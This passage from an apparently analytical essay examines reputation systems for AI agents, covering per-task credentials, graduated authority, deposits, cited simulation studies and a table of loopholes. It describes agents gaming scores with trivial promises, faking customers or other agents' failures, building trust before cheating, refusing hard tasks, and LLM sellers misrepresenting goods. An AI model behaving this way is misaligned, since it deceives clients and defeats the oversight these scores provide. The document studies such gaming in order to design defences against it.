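The paper proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering a specific context. A client who wants a legal document translated would look for a credential in legal translation from a body it trusts. Chishti and colleagues similarly propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. Another has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. For a security audit of software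 that handles $10 million, only the security cards count, and expert-checked results count for more than results from an automatic scanner.

Separate records stop an agent from using success at one kind of work to win another, but the agent can still choose easy tasks of the right kind. Legal documents, for example, include one-page letters as well as 300-page contracts. Weighting by the strength of the check makes the verdict more reliable but doesn't measure how demanding the promise was, since an expert can check a trivial audit as rigorously as a difficult one. Narrower categories would help, but they would leave each record with fewer entries.

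Graduated authority bases what an agent may do on its record. Agents with little trust face compulsory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, and the limits loosen as trust grows. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes cancelling an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation drops suddenly.

A limit on order size that rises with an agent's score reduces the damage from a misleading score, but it also makes the score more valuable to agents that want business, and so more worth gaming. If a high kept share is enough to raise the limit, a payoff-maximiser can raise it with trivial promises. Suppose instead that the limit starts at $1 and doubles each time the agent fills ten orders at the current limit. The agent then has to fill 100 orders worth $10,230 in total before anyone can trust it with an order for $1,024. Trivial promises alone won't raise the limit that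 far, though the agent could still fake the orders or disappear with the last one. A score-maximiser has no use for a higher limit and would respond only if order size counted towards its score.

The paper also recommends splitting a task until somebody can verify each part, which could make easy promises more common. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. An assessor who scores each step will find that the agent kept about 95% of its promises, but the client will get a finished job only about 60% of the time. Splitting the work for checking is sensible, but the agent's score should depend on whether it completes the whole job.

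### Which of these proposals anyone has tested

*Intelligent AI Delegation* and the reputation-card scheme are proposals, not experiments. *AESP* (2026) turns some of the DeepMind requirements into working rules, with eight automatic checks and a queue for human review, and sets out an experimental design to test them. *NostrAgent* (2026) includes credentials for specific capabilities and evaluates its design with an expert panel, benchmarks and a security threat analysis. Those methods can show whether a system works and is secure, but they are not designed to show which promises agents will choose.

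Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) partially tested separate scores for each kind of work in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. In their simulated job market, agents have a public score for each type of task, calculated much like the smoothed score but with more weight on recent work. With 100 agents acting at random, work became more evenly spread as the number of task types grew. A standard measure of inequality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64.

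They then let eight language models compete for jobs over 100 rounds. gpt-oss-120b won the largest market share, mainly by charging low prices, which averaged 55% of the client's budget. A simple program that selected the best-paid jobs had nearly as good a reputation but only a third of the market share. The agents made no promises, and the main results concern profit and market share, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate scores discourage easy tasks. It does include one form of assigned task, since agents that chose to train took a test that updated their public score.

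The evidence on graduated authority is weaker. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule in a simulation without language models. It found that the rule reacted well to a sudden decline in an agent's condition but largely missed a gradual one. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes granting trust for each skill separately, with people checking a sample of the work at one level, but does not test the proposal.

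Deposits have the most direct support. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers in a simulated market. Sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods when ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would forfeit if a buyer proved the claim false. This shows that deposits can deter false promises. But a seller that advertises low quality and delivers it never loses its deposit, so the experiment doesn't show that deposits deter easy promises.

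None of these studies rewarded an agent for its score and then changed the scoring rule to see whether it made bigger promises. The predictions for A and B therefore rest on arithmetic, and the last column below lists only the loopholes we can identify from that arithmetic and from published warnings.

| What the agent does | Repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Promises very little | Weitzman's credit for promises and output | The agent can promise late or redefine the units, and a ratchet makes promises shrink again |
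| Delivers no more than it promised | Credit for surplus units | The agent holds back if today's output raises tomorrow's target |
| States only probabilities it is sure of | Quadratic scoring on questions the assessor chooses, plus a bonus for success | Nobody can score a forecast when the user does the task herself |
| Refuses hard tasks | Partial credit for refusals, with random audits | The agent invites hopeless offers or puts clients off before they make one |
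| Pads its record with trivial promises | Credit adjusted for difficulty | The agent looks for tasks with mistaken ratings or fakes other agents' failures |
| Uses success at one kind of work to win another | Separate records for each kind | Easy tasks of the right kind still count |
| Builds trust on small orders, then cheats on a large one | Limits that rise with the size of orders filled, plus a deposit | A patient agent can earn its way up and cheat at the top |
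| Invents its own customers | Ratings that require payments to outsiders | An attacker can run one honest service and route the payments through it |
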